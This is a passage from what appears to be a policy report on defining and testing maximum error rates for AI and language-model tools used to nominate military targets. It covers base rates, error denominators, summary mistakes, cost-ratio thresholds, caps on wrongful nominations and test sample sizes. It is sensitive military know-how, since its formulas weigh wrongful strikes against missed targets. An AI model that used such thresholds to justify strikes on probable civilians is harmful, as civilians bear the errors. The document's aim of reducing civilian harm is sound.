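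Witnesses told Congress at a September hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. In a related clause of the Senate draft, Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the "maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". Analysts who stop reading intercepts and comparing satellite images themselves may become worse at spotting a model's mistakes, so a human check that worked when the Pentagon approved the system could fail a few years later.

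## Choosing which errors to count

A lawmaker who added a maximum error rate to any of these rules would first have to define an error. A system described as "90% accurate" can still be wrong about most of the people it marks. The Israeli military told the Associated Press that its AI tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy". The published statement contained no figure and no definition of accuracy.

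### Base rates and precision

Suppose a system examines 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are lawful targets and 970,000 are civilians. (These numbers do not describe any real place.) The system correctly classifies 90% of the people in each group. It therefore lists 27,000 lawful targets and 97,000 civilians as targets. Only about 22% of the 124,000 people on its list are lawful targets.

The developer could still call the system 90% accurate, because it classified 900,000 of the 1,000,000 people correctly. By that measure, software that marked nobody would be 97% accurate.

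Precision is so low because of the base rate, the share of lawful targets among everyone the system examines. Here it is 3%, so civilians outnumber targets by 32 to one, and a modest error rate among civilians produces more names than a high success rate among targets. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, applies the standard formula to mass screening:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

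The detection rate here is the share of lawful targets that the system marks, and the false positive rate is the share of civilians that it marks. (Wolf uses "detection rate" differently, for the share of false positives that a human operator catches.)

At 90% precision, the list contains one civilian for every nine lawful targets. If the system still finds 27,000 lawful targets, it can wrongly mark at most 3,000 of the 970,000 civilians, a false positive rate of about 0.3%. It would have to classify about 99.7% of civilians correctly, instead of 90%.

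A developer can lower the false positive rate by requiring stronger evidence, but the system will then miss more targets. Wolf imagines a rule under which 99% of the people marked are lawful targets, but only half of all lawful targets meet it. In the example population, that rule would mark 15,000 targets and about 150 civilians, and miss the other 15,000 targets. A commander might find that many missed targets unacceptable.

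Precision also depends on the proportion of lawful targets in the population, so it can change even if the software stays the same. If the military moved the improved system to a region where only 0.3% of adults were lawful targets, precision would fall from 90% to about 47%. The 90% reported for Lavender was an estimate of precision, so it would not necessarily hold in another population. To estimate precision there, a reviewer also needs the detection rate and the false positive rate.

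People often overlook base rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a breast cancer test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it.

Even rules that look strict can flag many innocent people. Pollanen imagines a system that checks everyone for 1,000 suspicious features and flags anyone who shows at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of showing each feature, so innocent people show five on average. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226 of them. That might matter little if it also found thousands of fighters, but if the city had only 50 fighters, most of the people flagged would be innocent.

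The errors may also fall mostly on one group. In another of Pollanen's examples, two neighbourhoods have 100,000 innocent residents each, but closer surveillance makes residents of one four times as likely to match any given feature by chance. If the system flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 features, it flags about 32,300 people in the more closely watched neighbourhood and 1,400 in the other. These are calculations about idealised systems, not measurements of real ones, but they show why a reviewer should ask for error rates by area and group.

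### What to divide the errors by

Suppose a system marks 1,000 people and writes a summary of 20 claims about each. One hundred of the people are civilians, and each of their summaries contains two false claims. Forces carry out 400 strikes, including 40 aimed at wrongly marked civilians. In another 60, the system identified the right person but he had left. The strikes kill 600 civilians in total, including bystanders.

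| Unit | Count | Result | Who gains from this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in a summary | 200 false claims out of 20,000 | 1% | The developer, who can lower the rate by adding easy claims |
| Person marked | 100 civilians out of 1,000 | 10% | The staff who locate and strike targets, because their mistakes do not count |
| Strike | 100 out of 400 with no lawful target present | 25% | Planners of strikes on crowded buildings, because killing 20 civilians counts the same as killing one |
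| Civilian harmed | 600 killed in 400 strikes | 1.5 deaths per strike | Civilians, because every death counts |

All four results describe the same campaign. The count of civilian deaths comes closest to what the public cares about, but it is a poor measure of the software because it includes bystanders whose deaths a commander expected and accepted. It also depends on whether anyone investigates the deaths. A reviewer who wants to judge the system before it causes harm would do better to count wrongly marked people and objects. The other counts are still necessary after strikes begin, since there could be many strikes on empty or crowded houses even if the error rate per person marked is low.

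Officials can make an error rate look lower without saying anything false by choosing a larger denominator. After US aircraft bombed the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade in 1999, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the allies had flown thousands of sorties and struck many hundreds of targets "with very few errors" (Tenet, 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*). Those errors are a much smaller share of the sorties than of the targets.

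The attacker's labels can also distort the count. The day after the strike in southern Lebanon that killed three girls and their grandmother, the Israeli military released video of it and said its jets had struck "just over 450 Hamas targets". If the 450 included the family's car, the military had counted a mistaken strike as a hit on a Hamas target.

### Errors that language models make

A tester also needs a list of what counts as an error in a text. People make most of the errors described here too, but a language model can repeat them across thousands of summaries.

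A model may invent a link between people. Viveros Álvarez warns that a system could mark someone who merely went to the same school as a fighter, or could find a pattern that does not exist. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the only incriminating evidence in several people's files was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which turned out to be an exam list with at least 1,000 students' names. The officer did not say what kind of software was involved, but a language model could make the same mistake if it read a list of names as a membership roll. A tester might count that error as one misread document or as 1,000 false links.

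Mistranslation can make an ordinary conversation look incriminating. The same officer said that the Arabic word for the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade launcher is also the word for "payment". Software once chose the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation missed it at first. The officer happened to be there and caught the error before it could put people who had talked about payments on target lists. On Democracy Now!, AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf later attributed the mistake to large language models, but the original account mentions only machine translation.

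A summary may also drop a caveat. If a caller says "I think they may have moved the rockets there" and the model writes "they moved the rockets there", the summary states a guess as fact. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that compressing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational expressions of doubt, and that more formal ones only partly replaced them. Intercepted calls are full of such expressions. A model can also drop limits of time and place. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives a financial example in which a finding about retail clients in one region during one quarter becomes a claim about everyone. In a target file, "rockets in the east wing in March" could become "the building stores rockets".

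A language model can mistake two people for one. Suppose two cousins have the same name, and one drives an ambulance while the other commands a rocket unit. If the model merges their files, it may report that a rocket commander drives an ambulance, which endangers the driver and his patients.

A model may also rely on an outdated record, the kind of error behind the Minab strike. Before the Belgrade bombing, every US database that listed the Chinese Embassy gave its former address, about four miles away, although American officials had visited the new building. A threshold for the whole system should cover these errors too.

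Finally, a model may leave out something important. In an example given by an Israeli soldier, software flags a house because its owner has links to Hamas, but the owner lives elsewhere. A summary could correctly name the owner and describe those links without mentioning that other people live in the house.

### Scoring a summary claim by claim

Testers usually score long answers by splitting them into short claims, checking each claim against trusted evidence and reporting the share that the evidence supports. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes several versions of this method. A later version, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to work out what words such as "it" refer to.

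*Trust Before Fusion* (2026) notes that grading an answer as a whole rewards it for being on topic and can hide wrong years, places, roles and names. Checking each claim separately reveals these errors, any of which could lead forces to the wrong person if it appeared in a target file.

A simple average, however, gives every claim equal weight. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) had a language model answer 6,733 questions and then rewrite its answers so that the most important fact was either false or missing. For questions with a single answer, such as which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the standard score fell only from 82.6% to 76.6% when the key fact was false, and did not fall when it was missing.

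Another measure was the share of answers in which any vital claim lacked support. This share rose from 45% for the original answers to 90% for those with a false key fact, so this measure was much better at detecting the change. But 45% is high for the original answers. Some of them may have been wrong, and others may have contained true claims that the reference documents did not cover.

Wanner and colleagues leave open how testers should choose the weights. For targeting, testers could start from the law of war and treat a claim as vital if correcting it could change whether the attack is lawful. In the warehouse summary, the vital claims would include whether the armed group uses the building now, whether the address is right and whether civilians are inside. The name of the company that owns the building would usually matter less. Lawyers and analysts could agree on the list before the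 test, so that nobody could downgrade a claim after the model got it wrong.

A dangerous summary can score well even when vital claims are weighted heavily. Suppose a summary has 20 claims, and each of the four vital ones counts ten times as much as each of the others. If the only false claim is a vital one, that the rockets are still in the warehouse, the summary scores 82%. A safer rule would fail any summary in which a vital claim is false, overstated or missing, and report the weighted score separately.

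This rule would also make the score depend less on how many claims a tester splits the text into, a problem that *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. For example, "The group has stored rockets in the north road warehouse since March" could be one false claim, or three claims of which two are true. Partial credit also needs care. *Trust Before Fusion* gives half a point to a partly supported claim, which is too generous if the unsupported part is the address.

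To detect omissions, testers need a list of facts that a good answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) extracted such facts from documents and had a language model rate each one from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and importance to the topic. It turned the ratings into weights, then divided the weight of the facts an answer covered by the weight of all the facts on the list. If the presence of a watchman's family has a weight of 1 and three other facts have a weight of 0.5 each, a summary that omits only the family scores 60%. It would score 75% if all four facts counted equally.

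Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are better at making supported claims than at covering all the relevant facts. Their results support this on two of their three sets of questions, but on the third, three of the six models did better on coverage. The method also depends on the documents, because the list cannot include a fact that appears in none of them.

Testers can look for lost caveats with specific questions. For example, the checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes questions about whether a summary omits words such as "may" or presents a preliminary finding as an established fact. In much of this research, language models also do the splitting and checking, which saves time. But people should check the vital claims themselves, because the judging model may make the same mistakes as the model it tests.

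### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose one program translates a call, another links the phone to a person and a third matches that person to a house. Each is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another, all three steps are right in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of cases. The three-step chain is wrong nearly three times as often as any single step. A chain of ten such steps would be right only about 60% of the time. For a three-step chain to be right 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 98.3% of the time.

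Errors at different steps are often related because the steps use the same data. If a database assigns a phone to the wrong brother, the name, the house and the summary may all be wrong. A tester would then record three errors if counting by step, but only one if counting by person.

When errors fall on the same cases in this way, fewer cases contain an error, so the chain can be right more than 86% of the time. At best, the same 5% of cases fail at every step and the chain is right 95% of the time. If the errors never overlap, it is right 85% of the time.

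Shared data is much more dangerous when one step is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases and a checker independently misses 5% of those errors, an error gets through in only 0.25% of cases. If both rely on the same wrong records, the figure could be as high as 5%.

The reviews before the Belgrade bombing had this weakness. An intelligence officer looking for a Yugoslav military supply headquarters used a method that gives only approximate locations, and chose a building about 300 metres from it. The target file did not warn about the method, so later reviewers assumed the location was accurate. They checked the coordinates against information an analyst had put into a database, a process Tenet called circular. The search for nearby embassies relied on the databases with the old address.

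The only doubt came from outside this process. Another intelligence officer, who had learned of the proposed target by chance, remembered that the headquarters was a block away. He phoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike and again when the aircraft was already on its way, but the strike went ahead.

Shared data can also make weak evidence look strong. A man who works next door to a militant's home will appear near it every day, but hundreds of location records may add little to the first few. Pollanen roughly estimates that a year of daily observations could be worth only about six independent ones if each closely resembles those from the surrounding weeks. A language model might write that "twelve reports" place rockets in a warehouse when all twelve repeat one intercepted call. A tester can catch this by tracing each vital claim to its original source and counting sources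 instead of reports.

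## Setting the maximum error rate

After a military defines what counts as an error, it has to decide what error rate to allow. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make an autonomous weapon indiscriminate, and finds wide disagreement.

A reviewer could set the maximum error rate by comparing the system with people, weighing the harm from false positives against the harm from false negatives, capping the total number of errors, or adopting a rule from safety engineering. These methods can give different limits for the same system. Below, a "wrongful nomination" means a false positive on a list of proposed targets.

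### No worse than trained people

The simplest limit is the error rate of trained analysts working without the system. If they wrongly nominate 4% of buildings, a system that wrongly nominates 5% fails. Setting this limit doesn't require anyone to put a value on a life, and a military that already accepts its analysts' error rate cannot easily call it impractical.

The human error rate is poorly known because most of the evidence comes from strikes that went wrong. CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, has analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* reports that in about half of the Afghan cases, forces had mistaken civilians for a valid target. The study left out strikes that harmed no civilians, so this figure is not the error rate for all strikes.

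The share also depends on who investigates. Azmat Khan's 2021 New York Times investigation, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, drew on 1,311 confidential Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. Misidentification played a part in only 4% of cases in the Pentagon's records but was a major factor in 17% of incidents at the sites the Times visited. Military investigators visited the site in one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. An earlier study of 228 US investigations, which The Intercept (2020) describes, found that 16% included a site inspection. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, warn that their analysis of the Pentagon records probably undercounts mistakes because it covers only cases where the military accepted that civilians had probably been harmed.

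Estimating a rate for all strikes requires examining the successful ones too. Khan and Anand Gopal did this in three areas near Mosul, and Khan gave the results in PBS News Hour's *Report finds disparities in civilian deaths from U.S.-led ISIS bombing campaign*. Of 103 airstrikes, 20 had harmed civilians, and about half of those had no apparent Islamic State target nearby. That suggests a wrong target in roughly one strike in ten. The sample is small, so the true rate for those areas could plausibly be 5% to 17%, and the US-led coalition denied carrying out some of the strikes. According to Democracy Now! (2017), the coalition's own data showed civilian deaths in about one of every 157 strikes in Iraq, whereas Khan and Gopal found one in five. A military that believed its own figure would have to hold software to a very strict limit, but it would probably undercount the software's mistakes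 in the same way.

A reviewer also has to decide whose performance to measure. In February 2010, a drone crew watched three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for about three and a half hours. Imagery analysts told the crew that children were present, but the troops who had to decide on the attack never learned of it, and the strike caused 23 civilian casualties (CNA, 2018). The reporting chain as a whole failed even though the analysts did their part correctly. If a language model is going to write the summary that reaches the commander, the fair comparison is with the information the commander receives now.

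Time pressure can also contribute to errors. CNA describes soldiers in Kunar province who had come under attack every day for a week and mistook children cutting grass for fighters. But at the sites the Times visited, misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance. Equipment can also change the result. Chamberlain (2013) reported that Larry Lewis of CNA found drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times as likely to harm civilians as strikes by crewed aircraft. A military that wanted its software to look good could use tired analysts with poor video as the baseline. It would be fairer to give well-trained analysts the same files as the system and as much time as the real task allows.

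Even a well-measured human baseline is a weak limit by itself. If people are wrong about one target in ten, "no worse than people" allows software the same error rate, which could produce far more errors because the software may propose far more targets. Human performance also changes. After CNA's 2009 analysis led to new guidance in Afghanistan, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, so a baseline from 2008 would have been out of date by 2010.

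### Weighing a wrongful strike against a missed target

A second method starts from the costs of the two errors. Suppose a building has a probability *p* of being a lawful target. Call the cost of a wrongful strike *C* and the cost of missing a lawful target *M*. Nominating the building has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the strike is wrongful only if the building is civilian. Leaving it off the list has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Nomination is the better choice only if

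(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *M*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *M*)

If a wrongful strike and a missed target are equally bad, the confidence required for a strike is 50%, the same as Norway's "more likely than not" standard. If a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target, the required confidence is 95%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the required confidence is 99%.

The bar applies to each building, but it also implies a maximum error rate. If every nominated building has at least a 95% chance of being a lawful target, at most about 5% of nominations should be wrong. This holds only if the model's probabilities match how often buildings are lawful targets. If buildings it rates at 95% are lawful targets only 80% of the time, officers who think they are applying a ratio of 19 to one are actually applying a ratio of four to one.

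Legal scholars have made similar calculations for criminal trials. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi propose deriving a numerical standard of proof from judges' statements that, for example, it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted. Under the formula above, a ratio of ten to one means that conviction requires at least a 91% probability of guilt. In *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, Jellema (2025) discusses the same approach for preventive sanctions, which courts impose because of crimes a person may commit later.

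The ratio of missed targets to wrongful nominations depends on the mix of buildings as well as the bar, so a 95% bar need not produce 19 missed targets for each wrongful nomination. Suppose 500 buildings each have a 99% chance of being lawful targets and another 100 each have a 90% chance. The system nominates the 500, about five of them wrongly, and leaves out the other 100, about 90 of which are lawful targets. If 1,000 buildings had a 90% chance instead of 100 buildings, the system would still get about five wrong but would miss about 900 lawful targets. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from the totals of the two errors whether officers applied the bar.

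Many people will object to weighing lives this way, and the formula does give an alarming answer when the military stakes are high enough. If missing a target is four times as bad as a wrongful strike, the required probability that the target is a combatant falls to 20%, so the formula can recommend attacking someone who is probably a civilian. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, rules this out with a minimum standard that soldiers may not intentionally kill anyone they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant, whatever the gain. Above that minimum, he lets the required certainty vary with the harm that errors would cause, but gives extra weight to the moral difference between killing and letting die. For most targeted killings of people who pose no immediate threat, he requires "conclusive reason". *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces his minimum with a preponderance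 of the evidence and argues that the extra weight above it counts the same consideration twice.

The usual reply to the objection is that every threshold implies a judgement about how bad a wrongful strike is relative to a missed militant. An army that attacks people with a 90% chance of being militants is acting as if a wrongful strike were at most nine times as bad. If nobody writes this ratio down, whoever sets the cut-off score chooses it. That is a good argument for stating the ratio, but Haque's floor would still forbid some attacks at any ratio. It is therefore safer to use the formula to raise the threshold above a floor than to set the threshold with the formula alone.

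Officers may also overestimate the harm of waiting. CNA describes a helicopter crew in Afghanistan who saw two people digging in a road and thought they were planting a bomb. The crew had no urgent need to fire, so they moved to another angle and saw that the two were children. Holding fire delayed them by a few minutes but did not lose them a target. If waiting does a tenth as much harm as losing the target, a ratio of 19 becomes 190 and the threshold rises from 95% to about 99.5%. Protecting civilians and completing the mission do not always conflict. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a finding that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell.

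### A cap on the total

An error rate does not account for how many targets a system nominates. A system that nominates 100 targets a day and is wrong about 5% of them produces five wrongful nominations a day. A more accurate system that nominates 1,000 a day and is wrong about 2% produces 20. If officers catch the same share of errors from both, the more accurate system does four times as much harm. Its error rate would have to fall to 0.5% to keep wrongful nominations at five a day.

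This is why CNA tracked both the number of civilians harmed in Afghanistan and the share of strikes that harmed them. Crootof likewise argues that AI can multiply accidents in war because it lets each operator engage more targets.

The faster system would be acceptable under the cost-ratio rule. Its extra 900 nominations include 885 lawful targets and 15 wrongful ones, or 59 lawful targets for each error, well above the required 19. But this calculation treats all targets as equally valuable. Planners usually put headquarters and missile launchers near the top of a list, and by the thousandth entry they may have reached a junior fighter or a half-empty shed. With a cap, they have to consider whether those later entries are worth the mistakes that come with them.

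A fixed cap on the number of wrong nominations has its own problems. An army that faces 10,000 launchers reaches it sooner than one that faces 100, although it has more targets it needs to strike. The cap should cover every nomination, because if it covers only those made by software, staff can get around it by adding targets by hand, perhaps with a higher error rate. Staff would also have to estimate the running total of wrong nominations. If they re-examine a random 100 of a day's 1,000 nominations and find two wrong, their best estimate for the day is 20, with a wide margin of error.

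### As low as reasonably practicable

A 5% limit gives a developer no reason to improve a system that is wrong 4.9% of the time. Safety engineers avoid this problem by requiring operators to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". In British workplace safety law, an employer has to keep reducing a risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The burden is on the employer to prove that it has reached this point.

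Suppose a system misclassifies 3% of buildings, and a new satellite image of each one would cut this to 1% but delay each strike by a day. If staff were preparing a target list weeks before a war, the delay would do almost no harm, so they would have to order the images even if the official limit were 5%. If the target were a launcher about to fire, the military could show that waiting a day was impracticable. But if it had never measured how much the images would reduce errors, it could not show that the harm from delay outweighed their benefit.

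The law of war already requires feasible precautions, and Wolf's test also weighs humanitarian benefit against military disadvantage. The engineering rule is more demanding because the military has to prove its case, and a slight disadvantage is not a sufficient excuse. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) takes a related position. It treats military weapon systems, including targeting software, as safety-critical, and argues that governments should make suppliers demonstrate compliance before purchase and reject systems that cannot support lawful use.

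By the same reasoning, a military may have to adopt software. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites an argument that the duty of constant care for civilians includes trying to use new technology, such as AI, to give planners more information. Under this argument, a military would find it hard to justify refusing a cheap program that compares target records with public maps.

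The rule's weakness is the word "reasonably", because the military decides for itself what is reasonable. An inspector can examine a factory, but outsiders rarely see a military's target files, and the people at risk live in another country and cannot vote out the military's government. A command that decides in secret which checks are practicable will reject many of them. The rule works better as a way to reduce errors further below a fixed limit than as a replacement for that limit.

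### Different limits for different targets

A single maximum error rate for every target would be too strict for some and too loose for others. Wood and colleagues point out that people can rarely judge whether using a system is permissible from the system alone, and that context usually matters more. CNA notes that rates of civilian harm depend on the environment, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation, so a higher rate in one campaign does not necessarily reflect badly on the force.

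A low average error rate can also hide a dangerously high rate for one category of target. Suppose a system nominates 900 tanks and 100 houses, and is wrong about 1% of the tanks and 11% of the houses. Its overall error rate is 2%, but 11 of its 20 errors are houses.

A headquarters is harder to identify than a tank because it may be an ordinary building whose use can change in a week. In March 2017, US-led forces bombed two supposed Islamic State headquarters in the Syrian town of Tabqa. Khan's investigation found that the intelligence on each was a single report from months earlier. At least ten civilians died in the strikes on the town. In Mosul, the military took a hospital off its no-strike list because it believed civilians had left, although analysts had seen images of children there the week before the attack. The maximum error rate should be especially low for buildings that have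 been removed from a no-strike list.

The table applies the cost-ratio formula to three cases. The ratios are invented, and a government would have to choose and defend its own.

| Target and setting | Cost of a wrongful strike, counted in missed targets | Minimum probability that the target is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Tank in open country during a battle | 9 | 90% |
| Suspected weapons store in a town, with time to check | 99 | 99% |
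| Person at home who poses no immediate threat | 199 | 99.5% |

### Uses that no error rate would justify

Some critics would reject the third row at any error rate. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes more than a decade of work on what happens when militaries remove meaningful human control from decisions about force. If losing that control is itself wrong, a more accurate machine does not solve the problem. Decision support keeps a person in the process, but the objection still applies if that person has 20 seconds to decide and approves nearly everything.

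Bo argues that following the law requires an attacker to do more than recognise an object, because a fighter may be wounded or trying to surrender, and judging this depends on context. She quotes the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who holds that even a system that is right 99.9% of the time is not good enough if the military cannot explain how it applies the law in the remaining cases.

Supporters of military AI can answer that people also misjudge surrender, and that refusing a more accurate tool leads to avoidable deaths. This argument is strong when the tool identifies a truck or finds an outdated record. It is weaker when the tool judges a person's legal status from patterns in data, because the test may only measure whether the tool agrees with the analysts who wrote the answers. A military can set an error limit for the first kind of task and prohibit using the tool to judge legal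 status.

### An example of a threshold

A limit also needs a planned response for when the system exceeds it. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan had one that worked. CNA reviewed the force's data every month, and in January 2011 it found that harm rates were worsening for several types of operation. Headquarters changed how it ran those operations, and the rates came back down. But by early 2022, according to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), the Pentagon had no staff dedicated to tracking civilian harm in this way, although it tracked its successes and failures against enemy forces.

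A badly chosen response to errors can make things worse. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots after a few had harmed civilians, but this left them with fewer ways to warn drivers, and CNA found that harm rose overall. Suspending a language model could also increase harm if staff replaced it with something less accurate, so whoever sets the threshold should also specify the fallback. Someone outside the targeting unit should also have the power to suspend the model, because Khan found that units often investigated their own strikes.

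The following statement combines the four methods. All its numbers are invented.

| Item | Threshold statement |
|---|---|
| Task | The system summarises Arabic-language records about buildings on a proposed target list and nominates those that an armed group now uses for military purposes. |
| Prohibited uses | Staff may not use it to nominate people, to judge proportionality, or to nominate any building that is or has been on a no-strike list. |
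| Unit | Reviewers count each nominated building once. A nomination is an error if independent evidence shows that the building was not a lawful target at the time. If reviewers cannot establish what the building was, they count an error. |
| Maximum rate | No more than 1% of nominations may be errors. The rate also may not exceed that of trained analysts who have the same files and deadline. |
| Maximum total | The command may make no more than three wrongful nominations in any 30 days, by estimate from a random sample and including those that analysts make without the system. At a 1% error rate, this allows 300 nominations. |
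| Missed targets | In testing, the system must find at least 70% of the lawful targets, so that it cannot pass by nominating almost nothing. |
| Conditions | Staff use only the tested model version and instructions, in the tested districts and dialects. Each nomination needs a record and a satellite image less than 30 days old. No analyst checks more than ten nominations in a shift. |
| Further reduction | Every six months, the command lists the available checks that would reduce errors. It adopts each one unless it shows in writing that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. |
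| Response to one error | Staff immediately hold every pending nomination that relies on the same source, and check each one against fresh evidence. |
| Response above either limit | A named officer outside the targeting unit suspends the system within 24 hours. Analysts recheck all pending nominations and take over the task at a pace that lets them read the evidence. The system returns only after it passes a new test and the legal reviewers approve it again. |

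## Testing whether a system meets the limit

A tester who checks 100 nominations and finds no errors has not shown that a system meets the 1% limit in the example statement. A system that was wrong 2% of the time would also make no errors in about 13% of such tests. A convincing test needs more cases, and the tester has to know the right answer to each one.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the system is wrong about a share *p* of its nominations, and a mistake on one does not make a mistake on another more likely. Each nomination is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, the tester looks for the error rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

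(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a system makes no errors in *n* independent test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 cases without an error, the bound is about 3%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), for small medical trials. They warn against calling a treatment harmless just because a few patients came to no harm.

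If the tester finds errors, the exact binomial bound is the error rate at which that many errors or fewer would turn up 5% of the time. For one error, the tester adds the probability of no errors to the probability of exactly one, and finds the error rate at which the sum is 0.05. The table gives the smallest test needed to show a rate below each limit.

| Limit | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
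|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The tester has to choose how many errors the test will allow before running it. Suppose a tester plans to run 299 cases and allow no errors, but on finding one error adds 174 more cases and applies the limit for 473, which allows one. A system that is wrong exactly 1% of the time would then pass about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%.

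Small tests also fail many systems that meet the limit. A system that is wrong 0.5% of the time, half the limit, would pass a test of 299 cases with no errors permitted only 22% of the time. With about 1,950 cases and 12 permitted errors, it would pass about 80% of the time, and a system at the 1% limit would still pass less than 5% of the time. A supplier confident in its product therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test.

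The usual formula for error bars does not work here because it estimates uncertainty from the errors in the sample, so a test with no errors produces error bars of zero width. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on simulated evaluations. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximation that works better in small samples, or a simple Bayesian method, and consider exact intervals wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that Wilson intervals did well on small pass/fail tests.

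That advice suits researchers who want a good estimate, but the exact bound is safer for approving a targeting system. Under a one-sided Wilson bound, a system would pass after 268 buildings without an error, and a system with a 1% error rate would do that 6.8% of the time. The exact bound requires 31 more buildings, and that small amount of extra checking keeps the risk to 5%.

The cases in these calculations are nominations, because the example limit applies to nominations. If the system nominates one building in ten, testers need files on about 3,000 buildings to get 299 nominations. They also need the same mix of buildings that the system will process in use, since precision depends on the base rate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US government's standards agency, NIST, distinguishes accuracy on test questions from accuracy on the wider population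 of similar questions. A military needs to know accuracy on the wider population, so testers should draw cases at random from a defined list, such as all the buildings that staff considered in a district last year.

### Similar cases and weak subgroups

The arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent, but buildings at one site often share a database entry, an informant or an interpreter. If a shared entry is wrong, the system may get every building there wrong.

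Survey statisticians correct for correlation between items from the same site by dividing the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of items per site and *r* is the correlation. With 20 items per site and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7. A test of 3,000 items then provides about as much information as 450 independent ones. If the system got all 3,000 right, a tester who ignored the sites would report an error rate below 0.1%, but the data would only support a bound of about 0.7%.

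Language-model tests often contain related items. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, cites a finding by Miller that standard errors adjusted for related items can be more than three times the unadjusted ones. When they are three times as large, the test is about as informative as one with a ninth as many unrelated items. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends basing intervals on this reduced sample size when texts come in groups. But calculating it requires knowing how strongly errors within a group are correlated, which can't be estimated from a sample without errors. It is simpler to test one building from each of 299 unrelated sites.

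A test with too few cases from a subgroup can miss a high error rate in that subgroup. Suppose 30 of the 299 files are in a rarer dialect and the system gets them all right. The upper bound on its error rate for that dialect is still 9.5%. A system that was wrong about 5% of such files would get all 30 right in about one test in five. To show a rate below 1% in each of five dialects, testers would need 299 cases with no errors in each, or 1,495 in total.

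Nobody can test every combination of dialect, document type, district and age of record this way. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Reviewers can instead choose the few groups where errors are most likely or most harmful, test each separately, and prohibit use on untested groups.

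### Varying answers, leaked tests and deception

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this with AI agents that fix software bugs. They ran each agent ten times on the same 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in all. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run. Scores still varied when they set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly the models choose words, to zero.

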